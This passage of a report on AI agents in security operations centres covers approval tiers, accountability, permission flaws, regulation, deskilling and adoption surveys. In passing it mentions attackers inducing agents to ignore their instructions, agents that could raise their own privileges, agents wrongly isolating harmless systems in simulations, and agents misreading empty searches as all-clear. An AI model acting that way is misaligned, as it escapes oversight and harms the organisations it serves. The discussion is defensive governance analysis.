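| 12:21 | The attacker logs in to another machine with an administrator account |
| March 24, 18:07 | The SOC quarantines the first device |
| March 29–30 | The attacker copies out nearly a terabyte of data |
| March 31 | The attacker deploys ransomware and resets passwords on 59,359 accounts |

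Capita aimed to respond to 95% of such alerts within an hour. This was a normal target, as the 16 other SOC services the ICO checked had targets averaging just over an hour. But Capita's SOC was understaffed and had fallen well below its targets for at least six months, according to the ICO's *Capita fined £14m for data breach affecting over 6m people* (2025). The law firm Ropes & Gray adds that the SOC often had one analyst per shift, and that the ICO thought isolating the device within four hours would probably have prevented the later damage.

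The SOC was right to quarantine the device, but by then the attacker had held an administrator account for more than two days, so the quarantine didn't stop much.

This delay was in looking at the alert, not in approving a proposed action, but an approval request sent to the same overworked analyst could easily have waited as long. The delay at the Dutch Institute for Vulnerability Disclosure in September 2026 was closer to an approval delay, since the team spent part of it agreeing on a plan.

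Automatic isolation at 08:00 would probably have helped Capita a great deal. Its software did take some immediate automated action, but left the device connected. The ICO doesn't say how many of Capita's high-priority alerts were false, so it's unclear how many harmless devices automatic isolation would have cut off each week. Testers had also warned Capita at least three times about how it managed administrator accounts, and fixing that might have kept the attacker on one machine even if the response to the alert had still been delayed.

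### Sorting actions into tiers

Few SOCs could estimate *W* and *D* for every alert, so a practical alternative is to sort actions into tiers in advance. Vallabhaneni, Cagwin and Wild (2026), in *SENTINEL-RL*, propose a system with three:

- The system reads logs and gathers other evidence without asking anyone.
- It takes reversible actions, such as quarantining an inbox, once a second AI model has checked the evidence.
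- It needs a person's approval for irreversible actions. These include disconnecting a machine or shutting down part of the network.

The system investigates suspicious logins. One component summarizes the connections around a machine, and another, trained by trial and error, chooses which source to check next. It can't give a verdict until it has evidence from at least two sources. A language model then explains the recommendation to the analyst.

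The design has two further safeguards. The system must write a script to undo each action it proposes, and it first tries the action on a simulated copy of the network. The simulation might show, for example, that the suspicious machine is the only server that lets everyone else look up web addresses.

On eight days of login records from Los Alamos National Laboratory, the system's verdicts had a precision of 91% and a recall of 87%. The test did not measure its containments. Vallabhaneni and colleagues also report no test of the undo scripts or the simulated network, so nobody knows how often either would prevent harm. They give a median of 6.3 seconds for a cycle that supposedly includes human approval, but their breakdown of that time ends when the explanation appears on the analyst's screen. They also say that every change to the network needs a person's approval, which contradicts the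 second tier.

The security company UnderDefense uses similar tiers for its own service. According to its *Human in the Loop SOC Design* (2026), software can read data freely and can make reversible changes, such as adding a firewall rule, if it notifies the SOC. It needs approval to isolate a machine, suspend an account, remove privileges or reset a password. When staff aren't sure which tier an action belongs in, they choose the stricter one.

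UnderDefense calls isolating a machine irreversible, as do Vallabhaneni and colleagues. Microsoft does it automatically and provides a button to undo it. Both positions make some sense, because reconnecting a laptop takes seconds but doesn't give back the hours its owner lost. Estimating an action's hourly harm and duration is therefore more useful than labelling it reversible or irreversible. If isolating a laptop costs $50 an hour and lasts ten hours, *W* is $500. If someone can release it within an hour, *W* falls to $50 and the threshold falls from 2.4% to 0.25%.

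The same approach lowers the threshold for the payment server. Suppose the $200,000 comes from two hours offline at $100,000 an hour. If the company can restart the server within 15 minutes of a mistake, *W* falls to $25,000 and the threshold falls from 80% to 33%. Practicing recovery could therefore justify more automation even if the detector doesn't improve.

Whether an action needs approval should also depend on the asset it affects, even if the action is easy to reverse. Anyone can delete a firewall rule, but a rule that blocks the company's bank could do far more damage in an hour than isolating one laptop. UnderDefense's "classify up" rule also has a drawback, because it can delay the response to an attack. The company says a wrongly blocked action in the middle tier causes a delay of minutes, but at Capita a few hours were enough for the attacker to reach an administrator account.

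Sometimes a milder action can avoid both a shutdown and a delay. Microsoft uses narrower blocks on critical machines to stop an attack from spreading while limiting lost productivity. Petri's *Microsoft Defender XDR Boosts Security with New AI Attack Disruption Capabilities* describes containment that varies with a device's role. Horvitz similarly recommended that an assistant do less, but do it correctly, when there is uncertainty.

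In the payment example, software might block new administrator logins and connections to unfamiliar addresses while letting sales continue. If these blocks cost $4,000 when the alert is false and prevent half of the $50,000 loss when it is real, the threshold for acting is about a 14% chance that the alert is real. The detector with 16% precision exceeds that threshold, so software could apply the blocks at once while a person decides whether to stop the server.

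UnderDefense also wants these limits in the code that carries out actions, not in the agent's written instructions, because an attacker may get the agent to ignore them. The agent can decide that a laptop needs isolating, but a separate program checks whether the agent has permission and, if so, performs one fixed operation. SOCs can raise an agent's permissions as it proves reliable, but UnderDefense says only a human administrator should do so.

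### Should machines stop asking?

Some people, including Aubley, want to go much further. TechTarget's *AI agent security must move beyond human-in-the-loop, experts say* (2026), from its Black Hat conference coverage, questions human approval as companies prepare to deploy thousands of agents.

The best argument for removing approvals starts with the attacker's speed, since even a diligent analyst will answer too late when an intruder can spread within a minute. The analyst may also make the wrong decision. In Anthropic's experiment, only 13.6% of the testers refused a planted dangerous command. UnderDefense warns that attackers could also flood reviewers with requests until someone approves the wrong one. Waiting for approval also risks the worse mistake, because an employee can get a wrongly isolated laptop back but nobody can get stolen medical records back. Requiring approval every time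 delays the response to every real attack in order to prevent some mistaken responses to false alarms.

This argument is very strong for laptops and ordinary accounts. With the figures used here, waiting for an analyst makes sense only when an attack is unlikely or the analyst can answer almost immediately.

The case for acting without asking is much weaker for payment servers, hospital systems and anything else whose failure can do serious damage within minutes. A faster attacker raises *D*, but doesn't make the software's verdicts more accurate. In the OpenSec simulations, every model took containment action against something harmless in at least 45% of episodes. Attackers can also exploit software that acts without asking. Someone who knows which sign-ins trigger a lockout could imitate them to lock the finance director out on the day a large payment is due.

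UnderDefense's own argument against full autonomy is less convincing. The company argues that an agent that is right 99% of the time would still make a huge number of mistakes, because it takes thousands or millions of actions a day. But most of those actions are searches, and a pointless search harms nobody. A SOC that carries out 20 containments a day with 99% precision would make one wrongful containment every five days. How acceptable that is depends on whether the containment hits a laptop or the payment server.

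Mistakes that affect many machines or accounts at once are harder to handle. A company could let software isolate up to 20 machines an hour and require approval for any more. That would handle most small intrusions and limit the damage from a faulty update. But fast-moving ransomware could also reach the limit within minutes, when it's most important to keep isolating machines. The company would then need someone on call who can quickly tell a real outbreak from a bad update and has the authority to lift the limit or stop the software. A limit inside one company also wouldn't have caught the Entra lockouts everywhere, because they affected only one account at the administrator's organization, and only Microsoft could have seen all of them.

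## Who is accountable for a wrong decision?

Suppose an agent mistakes an overnight software update for an intrusion and stops the payment server, costing the company $200,000 in sales. The agent *caused* the shutdown, perhaps along with an engineer who didn't tell the SOC about the update. The head of security, who let the agent stop servers without approval, is *answerable* for it, meaning the board can ask her to explain that choice and can discipline her. The company may be *liable*, which means it has to pay compensation or a fine.

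Accountability can mean explaining a decision, being disciplined for it or paying damages, and these can fall on different parties. When Capita's SOC left an alert waiting for 58 hours, the regulator fined the company, not the analyst on shift. An AI agent can cause harm, but nobody can usefully discipline it, and it has no money to pay damages. If someone later asks why it stopped a server, it will generate a new explanation, which may not match what led to the action.

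### Who has to explain the mistake

In the table, the agent's *owner* is the employee responsible for its settings and permissions.

| Model | Who can explain a missed attack | Who can explain a wrongful shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | The analyst who closed the alert, or whoever set the staffing if nobody opened it | The analyst who stopped the server |
| Copilot | The same people, plus whoever approved the copilot for this work if its summary left out evidence | The analyst |
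| Human-in-the-loop agentic | The approver if the agent showed her the evidence, otherwise the agent's owner | The approver for saying yes, the owner for the case the agent presented |
| Fully automated | Whoever let software close such alerts unread | Whoever let software take that action alone |

As automation increases, the people who have to explain a mistake are more often those who made decisions months earlier. Some may have left the company by then, so it helps to assign each permission to a post, such as head of security, and to record who approved it.

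A hired provider replaces the analyst in the table, and often the owner too. The vendor can explain a fault in its product, as Microsoft had to when Defender flagged DigiCert's certificates, but only the customer can explain why it let the product act on its own on a particular server.

Many SOCs would struggle to fill in this table for themselves. In the SANS Institute's 2026 SOC survey, 79% of SOCs used AI or machine-learning tools, but only 36% had built them into a defined workflow.

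### A permission nobody meant to give

Even a company with a clear written policy may be wrong about who can act. Elastic's *Kibana 8.19.20, and 9.4.5 Security Update (ESA-2026-96)* (2026) describes a flaw, CVE-2026-72665, in the web interface to Elastic's SIEM. The software has separate permissions for writing detection rules and for responding on people's machines. But a rule can include an automatic response, and the software did not check whether the rule's author had permission to respond. Anyone who could write and run rules could therefore trigger actions on the company's machines.

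Suppose a company lets a junior engineer write rules, because it assumes a bad rule only produces bad alerts, and reserves isolation for four senior analysts. This flaw could have let the junior engineer's rule trigger a response that only those four should control. The same would apply to an AI agent allowed to write and test rules but not to contain anything.

Elastic rated the flaw 8.1 out of 10 for severity and offered no fix except upgrading. It affected every version from 8.5.0, released in late 2022, to 8.19.19, and from 9.0.0 to 9.4.4. The US government's entry, NVD's *CVE-2026-72665 Detail* (2026), dates from August 13, 2026. The next day, the US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded no known exploitation but rated the technical impact "total", according to MITRE's *Missing Authorization in Kibana Leading to Unauthorized Execution of Host Response Actions* (2026).

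Elastic's security update ESA-2026-19 (2026) fixed an earlier, similar flaw that let rule managers add machine isolation to a rule without the proper permission. A company that installed that fix still had CVE-2026-72665, plus a third flaw that Elastic's *Kibana 8.19.20, and 9.4.5 Security Update (ESA-2026-95)* (2026) describes. For the earlier flaw, Elastic advised customers to check existing rules for responses that unauthorized users had added. A SOC could also test the permission directly, rather than rely on the settings page, by logging in as a rule author and trying to isolate a spare laptop.

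### What the Five Eyes agencies ask for

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) is the most detailed government advice on delegating to agents. The directorate wrote it with agencies from the other countries in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK). CISA (2026), a co-author, announced it on May 1.

The agencies want each agent to have its own identity and the minimum access for its task. The system should check permission at every request, not only at startup, and agents shouldn't be able to change their own privileges. A separate identity matters for accountability because when an agent works under an analyst's login, the log attributes its actions to her.

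They want the system's designers or operators, not the agent, to decide which actions need approval. High-impact actions should always require approval. People should also be able to watch an agent work, interrupt it and reverse what it did. Company policy should define who is legally accountable and who owns the risk.

The agencies ask for logs of every tool an agent uses, what information it retrieves and what it decides. They say agents should have no write access to the logs, and a person should review any request to delete them. They concede that the logs can be so long and repetitive that it's hard to find anything useful in them.

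Some of this advice fits a SOC badly. The agencies say organizations should use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Taken literally, that rules out most SOC agents, because security logs are full of sensitive data. The agencies also want an uncertain agent to stop and ask a person by default. That is safe for an agent that pays invoices, but if an attacker is in the accountant's mailbox at 2 a.m., stopping leaves the attacker there. The guidance covers agents of every kind, so a SOC has to decide for each action whether doing nothing is the safe default.

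In a July statement, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) was more encouraging about security work, saying agents could be a "powerful force multiplier for cyber defenders". It still recommended starting with lower-risk uses and expanding an agent's autonomy as confidence grows.

None of this is binding, but Crowell & Moring's *American and Allied Cyber Agencies Issue First Joint Guidance* (2026) advises companies to build "defensible records" of how they reduce the risks. A company that ignored the guidance could expect its customers' lawyers to ask why after a serious mistake.

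### What a record must hold

An investigator should be able to reconstruct a decision without relying on anyone's memory. For the accountant's 2 a.m. sign-in, the record might look like this:

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Evidence seen | Sign-in from a new country, then a rule forwarding mail to an outside address |
| Evidence missing | The agent couldn't open the travel-booking system |
| Verdict | Malicious, 85% confidence, 2:09 a.m., with the versions of the model and its instructions |
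| Authority used | Rule 14, which lets software revoke ordinary users' sessions, approved by the head of security on March 3 |
| Approver | None needed, or the analyst's name, what her screen showed and how long she had it open |
| Reversal | The help desk restored access at 8:40 a.m. after the accountant confirmed his trip |

Missing evidence is probably the easiest thing to forget to record. "No booking found" and "couldn't search the bookings" lead to very different judgments about the agent. Tsegai and colleagues found that agents often treated an empty search as a sign that nothing was wrong.

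The SOC has to save all this at the time. The Five Eyes agencies warn that an agent can act differently on identical prompts, so rerunning it later may not reproduce the mistake.

De La Cruz, Sahay and Al Mamun (2026), in *Governing AI-Assisted Security Operations*, also want the record to separate evidence from the AI's interpretation of it. In their design, AI proposes log searches, and separate software checks each one against company policy before running it. They point out that even a search that changes nothing can expose private data or run up a large bill, so searches belong in the record too. They haven't shown that the design works in a live SOC.

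### Does European law restrict automatic containment?

Of the four EU laws most likely to matter, one explicitly allows automatic containment and none bans it in general.

Under DORA, which covers banks, insurers and other financial firms, a firm's protections may include "automated mechanisms to isolate affected information assets" during an attack, according to the clause reproduced in Advisera's *Article 9*. Article 5, as quoted by the Secure Controls Framework, gives the firm's management body "the ultimate responsibility" for its technology risk. A bank can therefore let software isolate a server, but its directors can't pass that responsibility to the software or the SOC.

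NIS2, which covers larger organizations in sectors such as energy, transport and health, doesn't specifically regulate automatic containment. Its Article 20 requires management to approve and oversee security measures, and EU countries must make it possible to hold managers liable for breaches of the rules. The SANS Institute's *The Cybersecurity Talent Shortage Narrative Is Wrong* (2026) puts the maximum fine at €10 million or 2% of global turnover. A wrongful shutdown could itself be reportable, because NIS2's definition of an incident includes outages that no attacker caused.

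Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, restricts decisions about people that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. It doesn't cover isolating a server, since that isn't a decision about a person. Logging an accountant out for an hour probably has too small an effect to qualify. Suspending an employee because software labeled him an insider threat could well qualify. It's unsettled whether a long account lockout would.

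Adding a human approver may not be enough to avoid Article 22 of the GDPR. In the SCHUFA case in 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score can be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. By analogy, a manager who suspends everyone the software flags might not provide meaningful human involvement.

The EU AI Act puts heavier duties on "high-risk" systems, which include safety components of critical infrastructure. Under *Recital 55 Classification of high-risk AI systems in critical infrastructure* (ai-act-law.eu), components meant solely for cybersecurity shouldn't count as safety components, though a recital only guides how courts read the law and isn't binding. A 2026 amendment, published on EUR-Lex, ties a "safety function" to the provider's stated purpose of protecting health, safety or property. Ordinary SOC software therefore probably falls outside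 the critical infrastructure category.

Some cases are uncertain, though. Software that can halt a water pump to stop an attack may have more than a cybersecurity purpose. Tools that monitor employees' behavior could fall under the Act's separate category for employment. Digital Watch's older article *AI cybersecurity in devices deemed high-risk by European Commission* describes a Commission document that treated AI security components in internet-connected devices as high-risk.

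### What a service contract can shift

A contract with a managed provider typically lists the actions the provider may take without calling the customer first. It might allow the provider to isolate any laptop immediately but require a phone call before it touches a server. The contract should also cover what happens if nobody answers.

This list affects who is blamed for a mistake as well as how fast the response is. If the customer agreed in advance that the provider could isolate servers, and the provider carefully followed the agreed procedure, isolating a server because of a false alarm may not break the contract. The person who signed the list then has to explain the outage.

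Contracts also commonly cap what the provider pays for its mistakes, often at a multiple of the fees, and exclude lost profits. Suppose the customer pays $120,000 a year and the cap is one year's fees. If the provider wrongly stops the payment server and the customer loses $200,000, the customer bears at least $80,000 of the loss, or nearly all of it if the contract excludes lost sales. If the provider misses an attack that costs the customer $500,000, the customer bears at least $380,000. A provider therefore has less to lose than its customer from a rare, expensive mistake, although it could also lose the customer's business.

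Outsourcing doesn't remove the customer's legal duties. Under DORA's Article 28, for instance, a financial firm remains fully responsible for complying with the law when it uses outside technology providers.

To claim even the capped amount, the customer has to show what the provider did wrong, so it needs the right to see the provider's records. In a survey of 500 security professionals by the research firm Omdia, 55% named visibility into how the AI makes decisions as a top expectation of an AI-enabled provider, and 52% wanted regular updates on its accuracy. Rapid7, itself an AI-enabled provider, commissioned the survey and reports the results in *AI is Working in the SOC* (2026).

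### Approvers who can't really refuse

An approver can prevent a mistake only if she has enough time to check the proposal, enough skill to judge it, and the freedom to reject it. Her name can appear in the record even if she lacked one of these.

If three analysts working eight-hour shifts review 1,000 proposals a day between them, each proposal gets less than a minute and a half. If an analyst then approves a shutdown that would have taken 15 minutes to check properly, most of the responsibility belongs to whoever set the workload. An analyst may also not be free to refuse in practice, for example if approving takes one click while refusing requires a written justification and annoys her manager.

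Madeleine Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone" in her 2019 paper of that name. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Similarly, an operator with little control over an automated system can absorb the blame for its failure, which protects the company that built or chose it.

ISC2 (2026), which certifies security professionals, surveyed 856 who use AI at work. Half said their organization ultimately holds human decision-makers accountable when an action recommended by AI turns out to be wrong. Another 21% said it depends on how serious the problem is, and 18% said accountability was ambiguous or had no clear owner. When asked about acting on AI output without fully understanding how the AI produced it, 24% said their organization expects this often or very often, and another 40% said sometimes. ISC2 doesn't report how these two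 sets of answers overlap, but some respondents are probably accountable for decisions they can't fully explain.

A company that wants its approvers to carry real responsibility could check how often they refuse, and what happens to them when they do.

### Ironies of automation

Skill is harder to provide than time because automation can erode it. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued this in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial plants and aircraft. She observed that designers automate a job because they consider people unreliable, but leave people the tasks that the designers couldn't automate, usually watching the machine and taking over when it fails.

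Monitoring and taking over are both hard to do well. Bainbridge cited research showing that even highly motivated people can't keep watching for more than about half an hour when almost nothing happens. Taking over requires skills that fade without practice, and it tends to be necessary when something unusual has gone wrong, which is when those skills are needed most. The operator also needs time to work out what has been happening.

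She also noted that when a computer makes better or faster decisions than a person can, the operator can't check each decision in real time, only whether the result seems acceptable. Her final irony was that the most reliable systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators rarely practice.

A SOC analyst who investigates ten alerts a day handles about 2,200 a year. If an agent takes over and sends her only the two hardest each week, she handles about 100. She gets far less practice and sees few of the ordinary cases that would help her recognize a strange one.

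Bainbridge also warned that the first automated plants relied on operators who had learned the job by hand, and that later generations wouldn't have those skills. Her remedies included regular hands-on work and practice on simulators. A SOC could have each analyst investigate a few alerts a week without the agent's report.

### Happier analysts and fewer first jobs

It is less certain whether SOC analysts are losing skills, because most of the 2026 evidence comes from opinion surveys rather than tests of ability.

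The most relevant survey, published by the security automation vendor Swimlane, covers 500 security staff at US and UK organizations that already use AI. The fieldwork took place in August and September (Kitson, 2026, *SOC staff generally pleased with AI’s impact, but worries remain*). In the survey, 88% said AI had improved their job satisfaction, while 24% said it had limited their ability to build skills (Muncaster, 2026, *AI Boosts SOC Analyst Capacity but Limits Skill Development*).

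*Many expect AI in the SOC to make entry jobs harder* (Zorz, 2026) reports that AI had made work more satisfying for 91% of people who felt held back, almost the same as the 92% among those who said it had helped them learn. This makes sense if AI removes the dullest work, but it means a manager can't use a team's satisfaction as evidence of its skill.

People's confidence isn't good evidence that they will catch an AI's mistakes either. In the same survey, 92% of respondents were confident that they could spot an incorrect or incomplete AI recommendation. But in Bono's phishing trial, nearly half of the analysts who had the agent missed the attack that the agent had wrongly cleared.

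In ISC2's survey, 37% of respondents said AI had reduced hands-on learning at their workplace and 36% said it hadn't. Both groups could be right about their own workplaces, because a beginner may learn something from a copilot that explains an unfamiliar command but learns nothing from an agent that closes the alert.

The survey results are more consistent on entry-level jobs. ISC2 found that 56% of respondents thought AI had reduced the need for them over the past year, while 12% thought it had increased it. In Swimlane's survey, 47% expected a harder path into the profession, with 37% expecting higher entry requirements and 10% expecting fewer chances for juniors to gain experience. But 53% of ISC2's respondents also said AI was creating new kinds of entry-level roles.

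Estimates of actual job cuts vary widely. In the SANS Institute's workforce survey of 947 managers and HR staff, 16% reported that AI had reduced headcount. Among organizations whose roles had changed, 32% had reduced SOC and security analyst roles, more than any other kind. A survey by the security company Barracuda found AI-linked reductions at 56% of organizations (Pogorelec, 2026, *AI is taking cybersecurity jobs at junior and experienced levels alike*). The reductions in Barracuda's survey were evenly divided between entry-level and higher roles, whereas SANS executives described the losses as mostly entry-level (SC Media, 2026, *AI-related job cuts mostly hit entry-level roles, as AI skills become essential*). Part of the gap may come from what respondents count as a reduction, since some may include unfilled vacancies and others only dismissals.

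Job advertisements measure demand more directly. In the G7 countries, postings for senior-titled security roles grew 65% from a year earlier in the six months through March 2026, while postings for junior-titled roles grew 5.9%, according to figures from a Cisco-founded consortium reported by SiliconANGLE. Employers were mostly looking for people who had already learned the work somewhere else.

That may suit each employer, but it leaves the industry with fewer people learning to investigate. James Lyne, the SANS Institute's chief executive, warns that without enough beginners learning the basics, there won't be enough senior staff later. SANS sells training, so it has an interest in that message, but the human-in-the-loop model does depend on people who can tell when an agent is wrong. A SOC can check whether its analysts are losing that skill by testing them each year on similar staged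 cases, without AI, and comparing the results.

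## Which models do security teams use?

Most security teams say that AI in their SOC needs a person's approval before it acts. This answer shows who authorizes an action but not who investigated the case, so it doesn't establish that a team uses the human-in-the-loop agentic model. A team could give the same answer if its agent investigates every alert, or if its copilot suggests isolating a laptop and waits for someone to approve it.

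### The closest survey to the four models

The survey question closest to the four models is in Darktrace's *The State of AI Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), though none of the surveys here offers the models themselves as answers. Darktrace, which sells AI software for detecting and stopping attacks, worked with the research firm AimPoint Group to survey 1,540 people in 14 countries in October and November 2025, all at organizations with at least 500 employees. The table shows how they described AI's autonomy in their SOC, including the answers of chief information security officers (CISOs).

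| Answer | Everyone | CISOs | IT managers | Security architects | Threat analysts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI plays no role in decisions | 2% | 2% | 2% | 3% | 2% |
| AI only recommends | 13% | 5% | 12% | 25% | 27% |
| AI can act with human approval | 70% | 75% | 71% | 61% | 58% |
| AI can act independently, including some remediation | 14% | 18% | 15% | 9% | 9% |
| Not sure | 1% | 0% | 1% | 3% | 4% |

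The word "some" in the fourth answer means that it includes a SOC that lets AI quarantine phishing emails but asks a person about everything else. The 14% is therefore the share of teams that let AI do anything alone, and the share that lets it run most of the SOC must be smaller.

CISOs were twice as likely as threat analysts to say that AI acts independently, while analysts were about five times as likely to say that it only recommends. Darktrace suspects that leaders overestimate how advanced their organizations' technology is. That may be right, but analysts could also be unaware of some automated actions. If software contains an attack or closes an alert before it reaches the queue, the CISO who approved the software may know about it and the analyst on shift may not. Comparing the answers of CISOs and analysts at the same company would help, but Darktrace doesn't report doing that.

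About three-quarters of the respondents were executives, directors, managers or team leads, so the overall figures mostly reflect leaders' views. But human approval was the most common answer in every group.

### Two surveys on one base

The Prophet Security survey that Kohgadai summarizes seems to show lower adoption. Of its 250 respondents, 40% run AI in their SOC, 56% are evaluating or piloting it, and 4% have ruled it out.

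Kohgadai's autonomy figures are shares of the 40%, or about 100 people. Of these, 13% limit AI to read-only triage and 44% let it recommend actions that a person then carries out. Another 30% let it carry out low-risk actions automatically, and 13% extend this to medium-risk actions. Nobody gives it full autonomy without supervision. Multiplying these shares by 0.4 puts them on the same base as Darktrace's figures.

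| What AI does in the SOC | Darktrace, all respondents | Prophet, all respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, or nothing beyond a trial | 2% | 60% |
| Informs or recommends, while people act | 13% | 23% |
| Acts after approval | 70% | Not a separate answer |
| Takes some actions alone | 14% | 17% |

Prophet's 17% has a margin of error of about 5 points either way, so chance could explain the difference between the two figures for independent action. Among teams that use AI, however, the figures are 43% for Prophet and 14% for Darktrace. This gap is wider because the surveys differ in how many other organizations they count as users.

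Teams still evaluating or piloting AI could account for most of that disagreement. Prophet's survey let them say so. Darktrace asked only how much autonomy AI has, so a team with a pilot would probably have said that its AI recommends actions or needs approval. If all of Prophet's evaluating and piloting teams had answered that way, 4% of its sample would have no AI, 79% would have AI that recommends or needs approval, and 17% would have AI that takes some actions alone. Darktrace's figures are 2%, 83% and 14%. This calculation probably overstates the effect of the surveys' wording, because some of the "evaluating" teams may only have seen a sales presentation.

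The two surveys may also cover different kinds of AI. Two-thirds of Darktrace's respondents use supervised machine learning, a technique much older than chatbots, in which software learns from labeled examples. A detection product that uses it to score alerts arguably plays a role in decisions. Prophet sells investigation agents, so its respondents may have thought of AI as a separate product. Its sample also includes very small SOCs, with 18% of respondents' SOCs having fewer than five full-time analysts. Timing doesn't explain the gap, because Prophet published its lower figure for AI use nine months after Darktrace finished its survey.

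Prophet found no teams using full autonomy, but with about 100 AI users in the sample, the true share could be as high as 3%.

### How common are agents?

Estimates of how many organizations use agents vary even more. The lowest comes from the research firm Gartner, whose *Hype Cycle for Security Operations, 2026* (2026) puts market penetration at 1% to 5% for AI SOC agents and 20% to 50% for AI assistants, according to Dropzone AI's *Our Take on the 2026 Gartner Hype Cycle for Security Operations* (2026). But MSSP Alert's *Hype Cycle for Security Operations, 2025* (2025) quotes a Gartner survey from the previous year in which 42% of security leaders said their organizations were piloting or using AI agents for threat detection and response.

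Vendors' surveys give similar or higher numbers. Kelly reports that 39% of respondents to Dropzone AI's latest survey use AI for autonomous investigations. Torq's *2026 AI SOC Leadership Report Highlights* (2026) gives 56% for agentic AI. The research firm Sapio surveyed more than 450 CISOs and SOC leaders for Torq, which sells security automation. Splunk's *The Dream Is Real* gives 65%, based on a survey of 400 IT and security professionals by the research firm Omdia.

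| Source | What it counts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Dropzone AI, relaying Gartner | Stand-alone AI SOC agents in the market | 1–5% |
| Kelly, on Dropzone AI's survey | AI used for autonomous investigations | 39% |
| MSSP Alert, quoting Gartner | Agents in use or in a pilot | 42% |
| Torq | Agentic AI in the SOC | 56% |
| Splunk | Agentic AI in security operations | 65% |
| Darktrace | Agentic AI among the organization's security tools | 67% |

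Gartner's lowest figure covers only stand-alone systems that work across a SOC's tools. It excludes an "agent" built into a single vendor's email filter, but a customer using that filter could easily tick "agentic AI" in a survey. Vendors' "agent washing" could also inflate the survey figures. Darktrace suggests that executives and managers are more susceptible to this marketing, since they report above-average use of every type of AI.

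If Gartner is even roughly right, few of the 70% in Darktrace's survey can have a stand-alone agent that investigates a whole case and then asks for approval. Many may instead have an assistant that suggests an action, or a playbook that waits for a person to approve the next step.

### Copilots may be the commonest in daily work

In *2026 SANS AI Survey Insights* (Bromiley, 2026), 78% of the 536 security and IT practitioners surveyed used AI in their security strategy, up from 50% a year earlier. Microsoft Copilot was the most widely used tool, at 53%, although this figure could include the general office assistant as well as the security product. The most common uses of generative AI were analyzing logs (56%), explaining threats (51%) and writing code (50%). Analysts at eSentire were already using GPT-4 in much the same way in 2023.

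Much of this use is informal. In Bromiley's survey, 41% of organizations used generative AI for security under a strict policy, and 39% used it with no policy. In the SANS SOC survey, Crowley found that 36% had made AI or machine learning a defined part of the SOC's operations and 43% used it outside the defined workflow, for a headline total of 79%. The remaining 21% prohibited these tools or didn't know. The published chart has no category for SOCs that allow AI but don't use it, so the survey is a poor guide to how many SOCs are still fully manual.

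A SOC in the 43% might be officially manual, with procedures that tell analysts to look up suspicious commands by hand, while an analyst there pastes them into a chatbot. In a survey, her manager could truthfully describe the official procedure, and she could truthfully describe using the chatbot.

In Bromiley's survey, 7% of AI users, or about 5% of the whole sample, chose the category "fully autonomous". This may not conflict with Prophet's zero, because SANS defined the category as AI that "operates with very little oversight", rather than none, and the question covered all of cybersecurity. Respondents also had to choose between "fully autonomous", "mission-critical" and "mature production", so a company with a mature system that acts alone could have picked any of the three.

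Bromiley works at Prophet Security, and SANS Institute (2026) lists 14 sponsors for the survey, including Microsoft, Google and Swimlane. Many of the sponsors sell AI security products, but the survey includes results they would have little reason to advertise. For example, 63% of practitioners reported significant shortcomings when AI detects or responds to threats, up from 45% in 2025. Some of that increase may be because more practitioners now use AI and see it fail.

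### How closely do teams check the AI?

Among the AI users in Prophet's survey, 57% require a person to review every verdict before the alert is closed. The other 43% presumably let some alerts close without review. Kohgadai doesn't report how far this group overlaps with the 43% who let AI take some actions alone. The two groups may differ, because a team could let AI isolate laptops and still have someone review every verdict afterward.

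Senior analysts review a sample of verdicts at 40% of the organizations that use AI, and 32% test the AI on labeled cases or staged attacks. Nineteen percent rely on the vendor's accuracy figures, and 5% have no formal process. Respondents could name more than one check.

The usual way to judge the results is to ask how often the AI agrees with an experienced analyst. Thirty percent of users put agreement at 90% or more, 44% between 70% and 89%, and 22% between 50% and 69%. Agreement has the same weakness as accuracy, because software that closed every alert as benign would usually agree with a perfect analyst.

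Measuring recall would immediately expose such software, but only 25% of organizations in Bromiley's survey track it. More track precision (37%) or time and money saved (45%). So a typical team is better able to notice that its AI saves time than that it misses attacks. More encouragingly, 41% run AI analysis in parallel with their traditional systems, which can reveal attacks that only one of them catches.

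Analysts spend an average of 8.6 hours a week overseeing AI output, about a fifth of a 40-hour week, according to *The 2026 AI SOC Leadership Report* (Torq, 2026). Torq presents these hours as a shift from routine work to judgment, and 90% of its respondents say AI has improved the workload. But the average doesn't show how much of that time analysts spend on careful review and how much on clicking through approvals.

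People notice mistakes in AI guidance fairly often. In Bromiley's survey, 65% of respondents said that AI guidance had pointed them in the wrong direction at least once in the past year, and 22% said it had happened more than ten times. Another 32% said it never had. Some of them may have excellent tools, and others may not have noticed the mistakes.

### Would teams allow more?

Survey respondents say they would accept much more autonomy than they now use. In Torq's survey, 72% were comfortable with fully autonomous AI for incidents of medium severity and below, and only 3% wanted human approval for everything. In Prophet's survey, 13% of AI users, or 5% of all respondents, let AI carry out medium-risk actions.

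However, "medium severity" describes the incident, while "medium risk" describes the action taken in response. A medium-severity alert on a payment server could lead to a costly shutdown, and a high-severity alert on a laptop could lead to isolating the laptop harmlessly. A manager could be comfortable with AI closing ordinary alerts and still refuse to let it disable accounts. Severity is also often a first guess, made before anyone has investigated.

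Torq finds an even wider gap when it compares confidence with use.

| Task | Confident in AI | Using AI |
|---|---|---|
| Triage | 97% | 35% |
| Remediation | 95% | 37% |
| Containment | 92% | 37% |

Torq says the gap exists because teams' tools don't let them set limits on autonomy or see how the AI reaches decisions. Its own product is supposed to solve that problem, so this is a convenient explanation. Another is that being confident AI *can* triage alerts is different from wanting it to do so unsupervised. Bromiley asked specifically about decisions without human interaction, and got much lower figures:

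| Decision | Confident in AI without a person |
|---|---|
| Classifying threats | 49% |
| Prioritizing vulnerabilities | 40% |
| Triaging alerts | 37% |
| Responding to incidents | 37% |
| Confirming that a threat is real | 30% |
| Spotting abnormal behavior | 29% |

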